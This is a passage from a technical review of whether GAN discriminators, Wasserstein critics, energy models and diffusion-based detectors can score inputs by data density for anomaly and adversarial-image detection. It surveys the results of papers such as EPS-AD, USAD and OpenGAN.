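The loss doesn't always determine even the differences between scores. An example in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* has two real points, each at distance 1 from its matched generated point and $\sqrt{2}$ from the other generated point. An optimal critic must score each real point 1 above its match, but it can score the second real point anywhere from 0.41 below to 0.41 above the first, so the loss doesn't determine which real point scores higher.

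In the simplest case where the critic's score contradicts density, real data come from $N(0,1)$ and generated data from $N(m,1)$, with $m > 0$. Shifting every real point right by $m$ turns the first distribution into the second, so the Wasserstein distance is at most $m$. The critic $f(x) = -x$ is 1-Lipschitz and averages 0 on real data and $-m$ on generated data. Its gap of $m$ equals the upper bound, so both the shift and the critic are optimal. Because the shift pairs each $x$ with $x+m$, any optimal critic must fall by $m$ over every interval of length $m$. A 1-Lipschitz function can only do this with a slope of −1 everywhere, so every optimal critic is $-x$ plus a constant.

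An input at $x=-10$ scores 10 units higher than one at $x=0$, the most typical point, even though the density of real data is lower at $-10$ by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. A threshold that flags 5% of real inputs flags every input above 1.645 and none below it, however extreme. This also happens with trained networks. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a critic to separate two Gaussians, it converged to a linear function.

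The standard discriminator makes the same mistake here, because its optimal logit, $-mx + m^2/2$, ranks inputs in the same order. As the generator improves and $m$ shrinks, the logit flattens, but the critic keeps its slope of −1 for any positive $m$. If the generator's mean drifts from 0.01 to −0.01, the optimal critic flips from $-x$ to $+x$ and reverses its ranking of the inputs, although the generator was almost perfect throughout. A real critic takes time to follow such a drift, so its ranking near the end of training may depend on when training stopped.

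### High scores away from the data

The 2017 paper by Petzka and colleagues also shows that an optimal critic can score a generated point above a real one. In a similar arrangement, the real points are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the generated points are at 0, 5, 6 and 7. The function $-|x-1|$ is an optimal critic because its average scores on the two sets differ by 2.5, which is also the average distance between the points when we match 1 with 0, 2 with 5, 3 with 6 and 4 with 7. It gives the generated point at 0 a score of −1, which is higher than the −3 it gives the real point at 4. Most of the generated points are on the right, so scores fall in that direction even across the real data. Further training may correct this once the generator stops placing so many points on the right.

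Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022), in *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, construct a case in which the critic's highest values lie off the real data. They warn that this can happen for inputs outside the convex hull of the real and generated samples (the region that straight lines between samples fill). In the shifted-Gaussian example, the score has no maximum and keeps rising to the left.

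They had related problems when they used a trained critic to steer a face generator towards realistic images. The scores of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated faces overlapped heavily, though people could often tell the two apart. Further training, with a learning rate five times higher for the critic than for the generator, separated the scores better. When they trained only the critic, high scores for unrealistic images became more of a problem. That critic gave higher scores to images with bright lighting, and maximising its score led to extremely bright faces and a bias towards white people.

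The same team found that small changes to the generator's input noise could move the score across much of its range with no visible change in the face. The number of pixels partly explains this. If an image has $D$ pixel values and each changes by $\epsilon$, a 1-Lipschitz score can move by up to $\sqrt{D}\,\epsilon$. Their images had about 3.1 million values, so a change of 0.0564 in each could move the score by 100. They also suspected a component of the critic that compares images within a batch.

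For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the same formula gives 1.74 for an attack at the usual budget of 8/255. Such an attack can't raise or lower a truly 1-Lipschitz critic's score by more than that. Whether 1.74 is a large change depends on how widely the scores of legitimate images vary, which has to be measured for each critic.

### Scores under other losses

Several other GAN losses lead back to the density ratio. The least squares GAN trains the discriminator to output a target $b$ on real images and $a$ on generated ones, and penalises the squared error. At each point the best output is the average of the two targets, weighted by the two densities. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) states this result and *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves it:

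$$D^*(x) = \frac{b\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + a\,p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

With $b=1$ and $a=0$, this equals the standard discriminator's probability. Other targets scale and shift it, but the ranking stays the same as long as $b$ is larger than $a$.

*Fisher GAN* (Mroueh and Sercu, 2017) limits the critic's average squared output instead of its slope. The optimal critic is then the difference of the two densities divided by their mean, times a constant. This too is the standard probability rescaled, so it ranks inputs identically. The divisor depends on the constraint. *Sobolev GAN* (2017) generalises the result by averaging the squared output over some other distribution $\mu$, which makes the optimal critic proportional to $(p_{\text{data}}-p_g)/\mu$. Changing $\mu$ therefore changes the score, even with the same data and generator.

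The hinge loss discards the most information. It penalises a real image only if its score is below 1 and a generated image only if its score is above −1. Between these limits the expected loss at a point is linear in the score, so the optimal score is 1 where the data density is higher and −1 where the generator's is. *KGAN* (2017) derives this sign function, and *Designing GANs* (2020) presents the hinge loss as a way to estimate the sign of the log density ratio. *MCGAN* (2024) credits the result to Lim and Ye. A trained network is smoother than a step function and will give real images different scores, but the loss does not reward any particular order among them.

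Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Its critic is the input's average similarity to real samples minus its average similarity to generated ones. With a Gaussian kernel, each average is a kernel density estimate up to a constant, so the score is a difference of two smoothed densities. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar critic, the average distance to generated samples minus the average distance to real ones. The choice of kernel strongly affects the score far from the data. For real data from $N(0,1)$ and generated data from $N(1,1)$, the distance version gives 1.00 at $x=-10$ and 0.37 at $x=0$. With a Gaussian kernel, the score at $x=-10$ is practically zero because neither distribution has samples nearby.

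The table compares these scores on real data from $N(0,1)$. The first AUROC is for an outlier at −10 when the generator is shifted to $N(1,1)$. The second is for an outlier at 10 when the generator is centred on the data but has standard deviation 2. Ties count as half.

| Loss | Score at its optimum | AUROC, shifted generator | AUROC, wide generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | log of the density ratio | 0.00 | 1.00 |
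| Least squares | rescaled $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$ | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fisher GAN | $p_{\text{data}}-p_g$ divided by the mean density, rescaled | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein | transport potential | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Hinge | sign of $p_{\text{data}}-p_g$ | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| MMD, narrow Gaussian kernel | difference of smoothed densities | 0.69 | 0.83 |

MMD does best with the shifted generator because its score approaches zero far from both distributions. The outlier therefore scores below the 69% of real inputs that lie where the data density is higher than the generator's. The same behavior hurts detection with the wide generator, where an outlier at 10 scores about zero, above the 17% of real inputs that lie where the generator's density is higher.

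The first three losses rank two inputs $x$ and $y$ by density exactly when the data density differs between them by a larger factor than the generator's density does:

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)} > \frac{p_g(x)}{p_g(y)} \quad\text{whenever}\quad p_{\text{data}}(x) > p_{\text{data}}(y).$$

A generator that samples uniformly over all possible inputs meets this condition everywhere, and so does the wide Gaussian. The condition for MMD uses differences instead of ratios and applies to the smoothed densities. The smoothed data density has to differ by more than the smoothed generator density. The uniform generator also meets this condition, but the wide Gaussian does not. The hinge score can at best divide inputs into a high-density group and a low-density group.

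Even with a uniform generator, a Wasserstein critic need not give higher scores where real data are denser. Suppose 90% of real data lie evenly between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other 10% between 0.9 and 0.905, while the generator is uniform from 0 to 1. The small cluster is more than four times as dense as the large one. The large cluster has far more probability than the generator places around it, and matching the two distributions requires moving some of that probability right, past 0.6 and towards the small cluster. The optimal critic is $-|x-0.386|$. It gives −0.21 to the point 0.6, where there are no data, and about −0.51 to the small cluster.

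### A critic alone on held-out digits

Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, tested whether a critic alone could detect anomalies. They worked at Airbus and wanted to find faults in aircraft sensor data, but began with simpler problems. The first used 100,000 points in seven clusters around a circle. They trained a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, recorded the lowest and highest critic scores on the training points, and proposed flagging any input that scored outside that range. From a plot of the scores, they judged that the critic might be useful on this dataset.

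Their rule flags scores that are too high as well as too low. In the shifted-Gaussian example it would catch the input at −10, because no training point would score nearly as high. It can't catch an outlier whose score falls among those of the real data.

For the second problem, MNIST, they trained a convolutional Wasserstein GAN on the digits 1 to 9 and scored a test set that included zeros. The critic failed to separate the zeros from the other digits. They suspected the jump from 2 dimensions to 784, and added that the theoretical case for using the critic alone was unclear. Their paper also suggests another reason. A discriminator, they write, can only detect anomalies that resemble what the generator produced during training, and they quote the inventor of GANs as saying that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things". A generator trained on 1 to 9 is unlikely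 to produce zeros, so training probably did little to lower the critic's scores for them.

This result covers only one held-out digit and is a plot with no AUROC, so it does not show that critics fail on images in general. The same team did much better with the generator. They trained an encoder to find the noise input that best reproduces a given image, and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. With the digit 0 held out, the area under the precision–recall curve was 97%, against 80% for an earlier GAN-based method. With the digit 1 held out, it fell to 51%. The high figure for zeros suggests that a Wasserstein GAN can learn enough about the other digits to distinguish a zero from them, even if its critic's score doesn't reflect this.

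### When the generator surrounds the data

A critic can still rank inputs by density if the generated samples lie around the data instead of to one side. Petzka and colleagues proved in 2017 that when the real data follow $N(0,1)$ and the generator is an equal mixture of $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, an optimal critic is $-|x|$, which ranks every input exactly as the real density does. The same critic is optimal for a normal generator centred on the data with any standard deviation $s$ above 1, since the optimal transport plan from real to generated data then moves all probability outwards. If $s$ is below 1, the optimal critic is $+|x|$, which reverses the ranking.

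In this one case the critic has an advantage over the logit. Its scores at 0 and 3 differ by 3 however close $s$ is to 1, while the logit's margin shrinks towards zero as $s$ approaches 1. But learning the right critic, $-|x|$, also improves the objective less as $s$ approaches 1. Its improvement over a constant score is 0.80 at $s=2$ and only 0.08 at $s=1.1$.

There is a more general result for data on a manifold. *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems* (2018) trains a critic to separate clean images from corrupted ones, with no generator. It assumes that the clean images lie on a manifold $\mathcal{M}$, and that moving each corrupted image to the nearest point $P(x)$ on the manifold gives back the distribution of clean images. Then for any 1-Lipschitz $f$,

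$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{corrupted}}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{corrupted}}[f(P(x)) - f(x)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{corrupted}}\,\|x-P(x)\|.$$

Setting $f$ to minus the distance from the manifold turns the inequality into an equality, so this $f$ is an optimal critic. The uniform generator with two clusters violates the second assumption, because far more than 10% of its samples are closest to the small cluster. The rejected samples must therefore surround the data, and each part of the data must have its proper share of them closest to it.

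A detector of small perturbations needs to measure something close to distance from the manifold. In the idealised images with pixel noise of 0.05, a clean image lies about 2.77 from the manifold, with a standard deviation of 0.035. A perpendicular attack at 8/255 raises this distance to 3.27, an increase of about fourteen standard deviations. A critic that had learned the distance would detect such an attack as well as the exact density would. It would not detect unusual inputs on the manifold, because rare and common images there would both score zero.

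The experiments behind this are small. Gulrajani and colleagues used a fixed generator that output real toy data plus Gaussian noise. Critics trained with the gradient penalty captured structure in the data that critics with weight clipping missed. *Learning local regularization for variational image restoration* (2021) trained a critic on clean points on a circle and noisy points around it, and the critic's score approximated the distance to the circle. The network also has to be able to represent that distance. In *Weakly Convex Regularisers for Inverse Problems* (2024), a network restricted to convex functions failed completely, because real data rarely form a convex set.

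In all three cases the researchers made the rejected samples by adding noise or other corruption to real data. Ordinary GAN training does not push the generator to surround the data in this way, although entropy-regularised training can push it outwards. The closest evidence from a trained generator comes from Haloui and colleagues' test on clusters arranged in a circle. Their generator kept producing stray points outside the clusters, so the critic had samples there to score low. This may be why the critic's score looked useful on that problem and not on MNIST.

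## Training a critic whose score follows density

The ranking that an ordinary discriminator or critic gives depends on where the generator happened to put its samples. Several methods change the training, or add a second model, so that some network's output approximates the log-density of real data itself. Most of them produce an energy, a function $E$ for which

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}.$$

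The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dai and Du note that it is often intractable to compute, but a detector does not need it. The log-density is $-E(x) - \log Z$, and $\log Z$ is the same for every input, so $-E(x)$ ranks inputs by density and can serve as the score.

### An entropy bonus for the generator

In the energy-based GAN of Dai and colleagues, the critic gives each image a cost $c(x)$, which training lowers on real images and raises on generated ones. The score is therefore $-c(x)$. The generator trains to produce low-cost images, but its objective also includes a bonus for entropy, written $H$, which measures how widely its samples spread:

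$$\max_c \min_{p_g}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[c(x)] - H(p_g).$$

To see why this recovers the density, hold the critic fixed. The distribution that best trades low cost against high entropy is $p_g(x) = e^{-c(x)}/Z$. Putting it back into the objective leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log \frac{e^{-c(x)}}{Z}\right],$$

which is the average log-likelihood of real images under an energy model whose energy is $c$. The best critic maximises it, so

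$$c^*(x) = -\log p_{\text{data}}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The generator then matches the data without flattening the critic, because the entropy bonus cancels the critic's pull towards low-cost images.

If half the sum of squared probabilities replaces $-H$, the optimal cost is $-p_{\text{data}}(x)$ plus a constant, without the logarithm. Adding either term to the standard GAN objective doesn't make the discriminator's score follow density, because neither term involves the discriminator. The discriminator's optimum is still the density ratio, which is flat once the generator matches the data.

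The theory gives only a weak guarantee for regions with no real data. The optimal cost there includes an extra non-negative amount that the objective doesn't determine, so an empty region can't score above the real data. If it did, a generator that could produce any distribution would move samples there, and the critic would learn to raise their cost. Real generators are more limited. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, the generator turns 10 random numbers into 784 pixels, so it will hardly ever produce anything like an attacked digit for the critic to learn from.

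The entropy itself is also a problem. By definition $H(p_g) = -\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\log p_g(x)]$, and a GAN provides samples from $p_g$ but no formula for it. Dai and colleagues tried two approximations:

- For each generated image $x_i$ in a batch, find its $k$ nearest neighbours and their mean $\mu_i$. The direction $\mu_i - x_i$ approximates the direction in which the generator's density rises, so training pushes $x_i$ the opposite way. The method ignores the length of this vector and sets the strength of the push by hand. It also relies on straight-line distance between images, which means little in high dimensions.
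- Train an additional network $q(z\mid x)$ to recover the random noise $z$ from the image it produced. If different noise always gives recognisably different images, the generator's samples must be spread out. Up to constants, $\mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid x)]$ is a lower bound on the entropy, and the generator trains to raise it.

On mixtures of Gaussians in two dimensions, a standard GAN and an energy-based GAN without the bonus learned flat scores across the data, while the regularised versions captured the density to different degrees. One mixture had 90% of its data in one cluster and 10% in the other. The nearest-neighbour version reproduced this split closely, but the noise-recovery version ranked the clusters in the wrong order, giving the smaller one the lower energy.

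The nearest-neighbour version also did well on images of the digit 1. Dai and colleagues ranked 1,000 images, half real and half generated, by energy. The 100 most probable looked like the average training image, and the 100 least probable were strongly slanted or extremely thick or thin. For CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs, they switched to the noise-recovery version, which scales better but had failed on two clusters. They measured only the quality of the generated images and did not check the energy.

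### Adding the generator's density back

A GAN trained in the usual way already contains the information needed for a density, split between its two networks. Rearranging the formula for the optimal logit gives

$$\log p_{\text{data}}(x) = \ell(x) + \log p_g(x).$$

Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, used this identity to improve the generator's output. Their method, discriminator-driven latent sampling, leaves both networks unchanged and chooses the random noise $z$ more carefully. It defines an energy on the noise,

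$$E(z) = -\log p_z(z) - \ell(G(z)),$$

where $p_z$ is the simple distribution from which the generator's noise normally comes. Starting from a random $z$, it repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of $E$ and adds a little fresh noise. After many steps it passes the final $z$ through the generator. If the discriminator is optimal and the generator covers all the data, the resulting images follow $p_{\text{data}}$. On CIFAR-10 this raised the Inception Score, a measure of sample quality, from 8.22 to 9.09 with no further training.

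The sampler never has to compute $p_g(x)$, because passing noise through the generator already produces images distributed according to $p_g$, and the logit only has to correct their frequencies. A detector, however, needs the value of $\log p_g$ at an image that came from elsewhere. Usually no noise vector reproduces that image exactly, so the generator's density there is zero.

Che and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to the generator's output so that it covers the whole space. The density then exists everywhere, as an average over all possible $z$:

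$$p_g(x) = \int p_z(z)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\, G(z),\, \sigma^2 I)\,dz.$$

Random sampling can't estimate this integral for a realistic image. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and 3,072 pixel values, a generated image that differs from $x$ by 0.06 in every value contributes $e^{676}$ times less than one that differs by 0.05. Nearly all of the total comes from the few closest images, so each input requires its own search through the noise space.

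Even if $\log p_g$ is known, the logit has to be very accurate. In the earlier idealised example with too narrow a generator, if the logit rose by a third more than it should, the error would cancel the entire 605-nat fall in density. The density-chasm problem makes errors of that size likely for a single classifier.

Reweighting a generator's samples also cannot restore kinds of image that the generator never produces. The identity doesn't hold exactly for Wasserstein critics either. Che and colleagues show that $p_g$ and an optimal critic together do not determine $p_{\text{data}}$, but argue that treating the critic's output as a logit is a workable approximation for sampling.

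One option is to replace the generator with a model whose density can be computed. Dai and Du call the result a residual energy model. It multiplies a known base density by $e^{-\tilde{E}(x)}$, so the new energy $\tilde{E}$ only has to correct the base. Rhodes and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, using as the base a normalising flow, which is an invertible network that gives exact densities. The flow alone achieved 1.12 bits per dimension, and correcting it with a classifier lowered this to about 1.09. Most of the density estimate came from the flow, so the discriminator would contribute little to a detector built this way.

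### An energy model alongside the GAN

Wu, Gao and Zha (2019), in *Stein Bridging*, kept the GAN and trained a separate energy network next to it. The GAN produces samples, and the energy network, which is the part a detector would use, supplies the density. Writing $p_E$ for the energy network's distribution, they minimise

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) + \lambda_1\, S(p_{\text{data}}, p_E) + \lambda_2\, S(p_g, p_E).$$

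The first term is the usual Wasserstein GAN loss. The second fits the energy network to real data, and the third makes the two models agree with each other. $S$ is the Stein discrepancy,

$$S(q,p) = \sup_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\nabla \log p(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla\cdot f(x)\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over smooth vector-valued functions. If $q$ and $p$ are equal, the expectation is zero for every such $f$, and a rich enough class of functions detects any difference. The formula involves $p_E$ only through the gradient of its logarithm, which is $-\nabla E(x)$, so the unknown constant $Z$ drops out.

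Besides the generator and its critic, training needs the energy network and either another network to play the role of $f$ or a kernel that compares every pair of images in a batch, which makes the system larger. The gradient also carries limited information about the relative sizes of well-separated groups in the data. Doubling the share of one group leaves $\nabla \log p$ inside each group practically unchanged, so the loss hardly constrains how scores compare between groups, and a detector with a single threshold needs that comparison.

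Wu and colleagues tested the energy network as an outlier detector on CIFAR-10. Ordinary test images were the legitimate inputs, and they ran it against four other sets:

- flipped test images, which a good density model should not be able to tell from the originals
- random noise
- averages of two images from different classes
- photographs of bedrooms from the LSUN collection

Wu and colleagues published detection curves but no AUROC figures. On the last three sets, the jointly trained energy network came close to the best method and did much better than both an energy network trained alone and the energy-based GAN of Dai and colleagues. The best method was an older pairing of a generator with an energy function, but it also rated flipped images as less probable than the originals. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to capture what the images show.

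Two results suggest that the entropy bonus is hard to make work. One is the weak result for the energy-based GAN. The other comes from points arranged in two spirals, where Dai and colleagues used the bonus and recovered the shape of the density, but Wu and colleagues got something close to a uniform distribution. The joint method looks better, but the evidence for it comes from inputs that visibly differ from CIFAR-10 photographs. Wu and colleagues did not test it on adversarial examples.

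### Chains of easy comparisons

Telescoping ratio estimation avoids the density-chasm problem by replacing one classification that is too easy with several harder ones. Let $p_0$ be the real data and $p_m$ a distribution with a known density, such as a Gaussian. Then

$$\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_{k+1}(x)},$$

because the intermediate densities cancel. Rhodes and colleagues make samples from the intermediate distributions by mixing a real image $x_0$ with a noise sample $x_m$,

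$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;x_0 + \alpha_k x_m,$$

with $\alpha_k$ rising from 0 to 1. They then train one classifier for each neighbouring pair and add up the logits. In their example of a very narrow and a broad Gaussian, the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. On images of handwritten digits the number of intermediate steps hardly mattered between 5 and 30.

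At test time every classifier in the chain scores the same input, although each was trained on a different degree of noise. The classifier at the noisy end was never trained on clean photographs. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found it did no harm in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers share most of their weights. Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, attribute the method's failure on CIFAR-10, where its samples do not resemble photographs, to this mismatch and to small errors that add up along the chain.

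Yadin and colleagues use a single network that looks at an image and predicts how much noise someone has added to it. Level 0 is a clean image and level $T+1$ is pure Gaussian noise, with about a thousand levels between them in their CIFAR-10 experiments. If training uses all levels equally often, Bayes' rule gives the log-density of clean images as

$$\log p_{\text{data}}(x) = \log P(0\mid x) - \log P(T+1\mid x) + \log \mathcal{N}(x; 0, I).$$

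Everything on the right comes from one forward pass and the standard formula for a Gaussian.

The formula uses the probability the classifier assigns to its most extreme possible mistake, labeling a clean image as pure noise. Ordinary classification loss barely trains the classifier to get this probability right. A network trained on that loss alone gave sensible probabilities near the true noise level and erratic ones far from it. Its density estimate came to 8.27 bits per dimension, worse than the 8 bits obtained by giving all 256 values of each pixel equal probability.

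The remedy rests on a theorem that links the classifier to a denoiser. With $F(x,t) = \log P(T+1\mid x) - \log P(t\mid x)$, the best estimate of the noise $\varepsilon$ in an image $x_t$ at level $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t] = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\nabla F(x_t,t) + x_t\big),$$

where $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise at that level. Training can therefore also penalise errors in the predicted noise, which ties together the probabilities for distant levels. Denoising loss alone gave 9.32 bits per dimension, because it can't detect a constant added to the output for one noise level. The two losses together gave 3.38, and better spacing of the noise levels brought this down to 2.89.

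That is a good figure for CIFAR-10. The most accurate model in the paper's comparison reaches 2.65 but needs 10,000 network evaluations per image. The figure may be inaccurate, though, because nothing forces a density read off a classifier to sum to one. Rhodes and colleagues had this problem with a single classifier on handwritten digits, where the direct reading was 1.33 bits per dimension and two independent estimates were 1.45 and 1.48. Such an error would affect a ranking only if it varied from image to image.

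Scoring an image takes little compute, but training takes more than it does for an ordinary classifier because the loss contains the network's gradient with respect to the image. Yadin and colleagues suggest OOD detection as an application but did not try it. This method has the best evidence on photographs of those that give a single number approximating log-density, and it uses neither a generator nor a critic.

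### Detecting attacks with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Its output can be used to compute $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, a vector that points in the direction in which density rises fastest among images with noise level $t$. This vector, which is also called a score in the diffusion literature, tends to be short near typical images and long far from them. Detectors built on it are now the main alternative to a GAN critic for finding adversarial inputs, and they can use a pretrained diffusion model.

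Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, introduced the best-known of them, EPS-AD. It adds noise to the test image at many levels and averages the vectors that the diffusion model returns:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,T)}\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

It then does the same for a set of natural images and uses maximum mean discrepancy with a learned kernel to measure how far the test image's average is from theirs. A large distance marks the image as suspect.

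The averaging helps because the best noise level varies. At any single level, the lengths of the vectors for natural and attacked images overlap considerably. Zhang and colleagues also analyse the case in which real images follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. An adversarial change $\delta$ then shifts the average vector by

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\delta}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2}\right],$$

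where $\gamma_t$ is the factor by which level $t$ shrinks the image and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise it adds. With too much noise the shift fades, so the detector uses only the first 20 of 1,000 levels on CIFAR-10 and the first 50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

At a budget of 4/255, EPS-AD had an AUROC of at least 0.999 against all seven attacks tested on CIFAR-10, and 1.000 against all seven on ImageNet. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues' kernel density method reached 0.901, and Lee and colleagues' class-distance method reached 0.986. EPS-AD does not require access to the classifier. It did equally well on ImageNet when the attacker built the adversarial examples for a different network, while the class-distance method's AUROC against PGD fell from 0.977 to 0.770.

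Much of the detector's strength on ImageNet comes from the direction of the diffusion model's output vector, which a single density value doesn't contain. The paper also tests simpler detectors that use only the vector's length, which is closer to a critic's single number. Against the basic iterative method, a repeated form of FGSM, the length at one noise level had an AUROC of 0.721 on ImageNet, the length of the averaged vector had 0.922, and the full comparison with natural images had 1.000. When the attack limited the total squared change instead of the change to each pixel, the two lengths had AUROCs of only 0.676 and 0.717.

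All the attacks in these comparisons targeted the classifier. Zhang and colleagues call two of them adaptive, including AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but neither is designed to fool the detector. The iterative attacks also ran for only five steps each.

Later detectors have moved away from using the diffusion model to measure density. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) passes clean and attacked images through a pre-trained diffusion model and trains an ordinary image classifier to tell the results apart, so it needs attacked images for training. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) estimates the distribution of the noise that FGSM adds, varies it to imitate other attacks, and trains a detector on the results. The detector reached an AUROC above 0.99 against two attacks it had not trained on, and EPS-AD also performed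 well in the paper's tests, but the attacker in those tests knew nothing about the detector. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) warns that even a diffusion model may estimate density inaccurately. The warning concerns defences that use the model to clean attacked images, but it applies equally to using the model to measure density.

The most direct criticism comes from *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which cites earlier work on attacks and describes EPS-AD as vulnerable to an attacker who knows about the diffusion model. The paper does not attack EPS-AD or compare its own method with it directly. The USAD detector has no generative model. It tests whether the classifier's internal features for a batch of recent inputs differ from those of known clean images in how widely they spread and how they respond to a little added noise.

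Zhou and colleagues did attack their own detector, using a version of PGD that raises the classifier's error while lowering the detector's test statistic. The table shows their results beside the AUROC figures for single images. Their results are the shares of attacked batches caught at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Data and attack | Result | Did the attack target the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
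| EPS-AD (Zhang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, seven attacks, 4/255 | AUROC 0.999–1.000 | No |
| EPS-AD (Zhang and colleagues) | ImageNet, seven attacks, 4/255 | AUROC 1.000 | No |
| *Perturbation Forgery* | ImageNet100, two unseen attacks | AUROC 0.993 and 0.994 | No |
| *USAD* | CIFAR-10, PGD, 4/255, batches of 10 | 100% of batches caught | No |
| *USAD* | CIFAR-10, adaptive PGD, 4/255, batches of 10 | 82% of batches caught | Yes |
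| *USAD* | CIFAR-10, adaptive PGD, 4/255, batches of 20 | 99.8% of batches caught | Yes |

Used alone, the test of feature spread caught every batch of 10 under ordinary PGD, which doesn't account for the test, but only 19% when the attack targeted it. Combining it with the noise test recovered most of the lost detection, and larger batches recovered the rest. But these batches consisted entirely of attacked images. When 40 of 50 images in a batch were clean, the combined test caught only 35% of batches, even under ordinary PGD. The test also doesn't identify which images to reject, and harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger it.

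## Choosing what the discriminator learns to reject

A discriminator can train against any collection of examples, not only its own generator's samples. The distribution of these examples is the reference distribution, with density $r(x)$. The earlier derivation for the standard loss still holds, so with equal numbers of real and rejected examples the best logit is

$$\ell^*(x) = \log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log r(x).$$

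A discriminator gives an input a low score where the examples it was trained to reject are common relative to real ones. Where neither kind occurs, the loss doesn't determine the score. The choice of examples to reject therefore affects which inputs the detector can catch. Researchers have trained discriminators to reject ordinary generator samples, samples held at the edge of the data, real outliers mixed with generated ones, and attacked images.

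### Ordinary generator samples

With the usual GAN objective, $r$ is the generator's distribution $p_g$. Training then needs no examples of the inputs to be detected, and the generator keeps supplying samples close to what the discriminator currently accepts. But if the generator succeeds, its samples match the real data distribution and the score becomes flat.

In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) trained ordinary GANs on some of the classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and tracked how well the discriminator separated those classes from the left-out ones throughout training. The best discriminators came from the middle of training, and longer training did not reliably help. Success at separating real from generated images did not correlate with success at separating the training classes from the left-out ones, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.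 Choosing the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) or the one with the lowest training error did not work either.

They blame the generator's drift towards the data and the instability of GAN training. But their discriminators could still recognise generated images easily, so the generator had not come close to matching the data. The density chasm may partly explain the failure, since a discriminator can succeed at such an easy task without learning the features that would expose an outlier.

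### Samples held at the edge of the data

Another approach is to generate samples just outside the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed why nearby outliers are useful in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They trained a small classifier on two clouds of points, plus 100 outliers on which it had to give both classes equal probability. The classifier remained overconfident in empty regions near the clouds when the outliers came from a box 100 units wide. When they came from a box 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clouds, even when tested across the larger box.

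To produce such outliers for images, they trained a generator together with the classifier $P_\theta$:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y\mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The term with $\beta$ compares the classifier's output on generated images with $\mathcal{U}$, the uniform distribution over classes. It trains the classifier to give near-uniform outputs on generated images, and moves the generator's samples to regions where the classifier already does so. The last two terms are the GAN objective, which keeps those samples near the data.

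The resulting detector scores an input by the classifier's highest class probability and does not use the discriminator. For a classifier of house numbers, joint training raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.976 with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.466 to only 0.668. These figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and reported the best test result.

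Later work casts doubt on whether the generator's samples follow the boundary of the data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) repeated the method on two-dimensional data. Even after much tuning, the samples lay close to the data but covered only part of its boundary, and they varied too little to improve detection. The objective does not force the samples to surround the data, because a classifier can also be unsure along the line between two classes. The paper also notes that the original demonstration started from a classifier already trained on hand-sampled outliers near the data, which probably guided the generator there. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) found the same gaps. It avoids them by perturbing each training example in directions that lead off the data manifold, so that every part of the data has outliers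 nearby.

Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, changed the GAN loss so that the discriminator's own score could be thresholded. Their generator minimises

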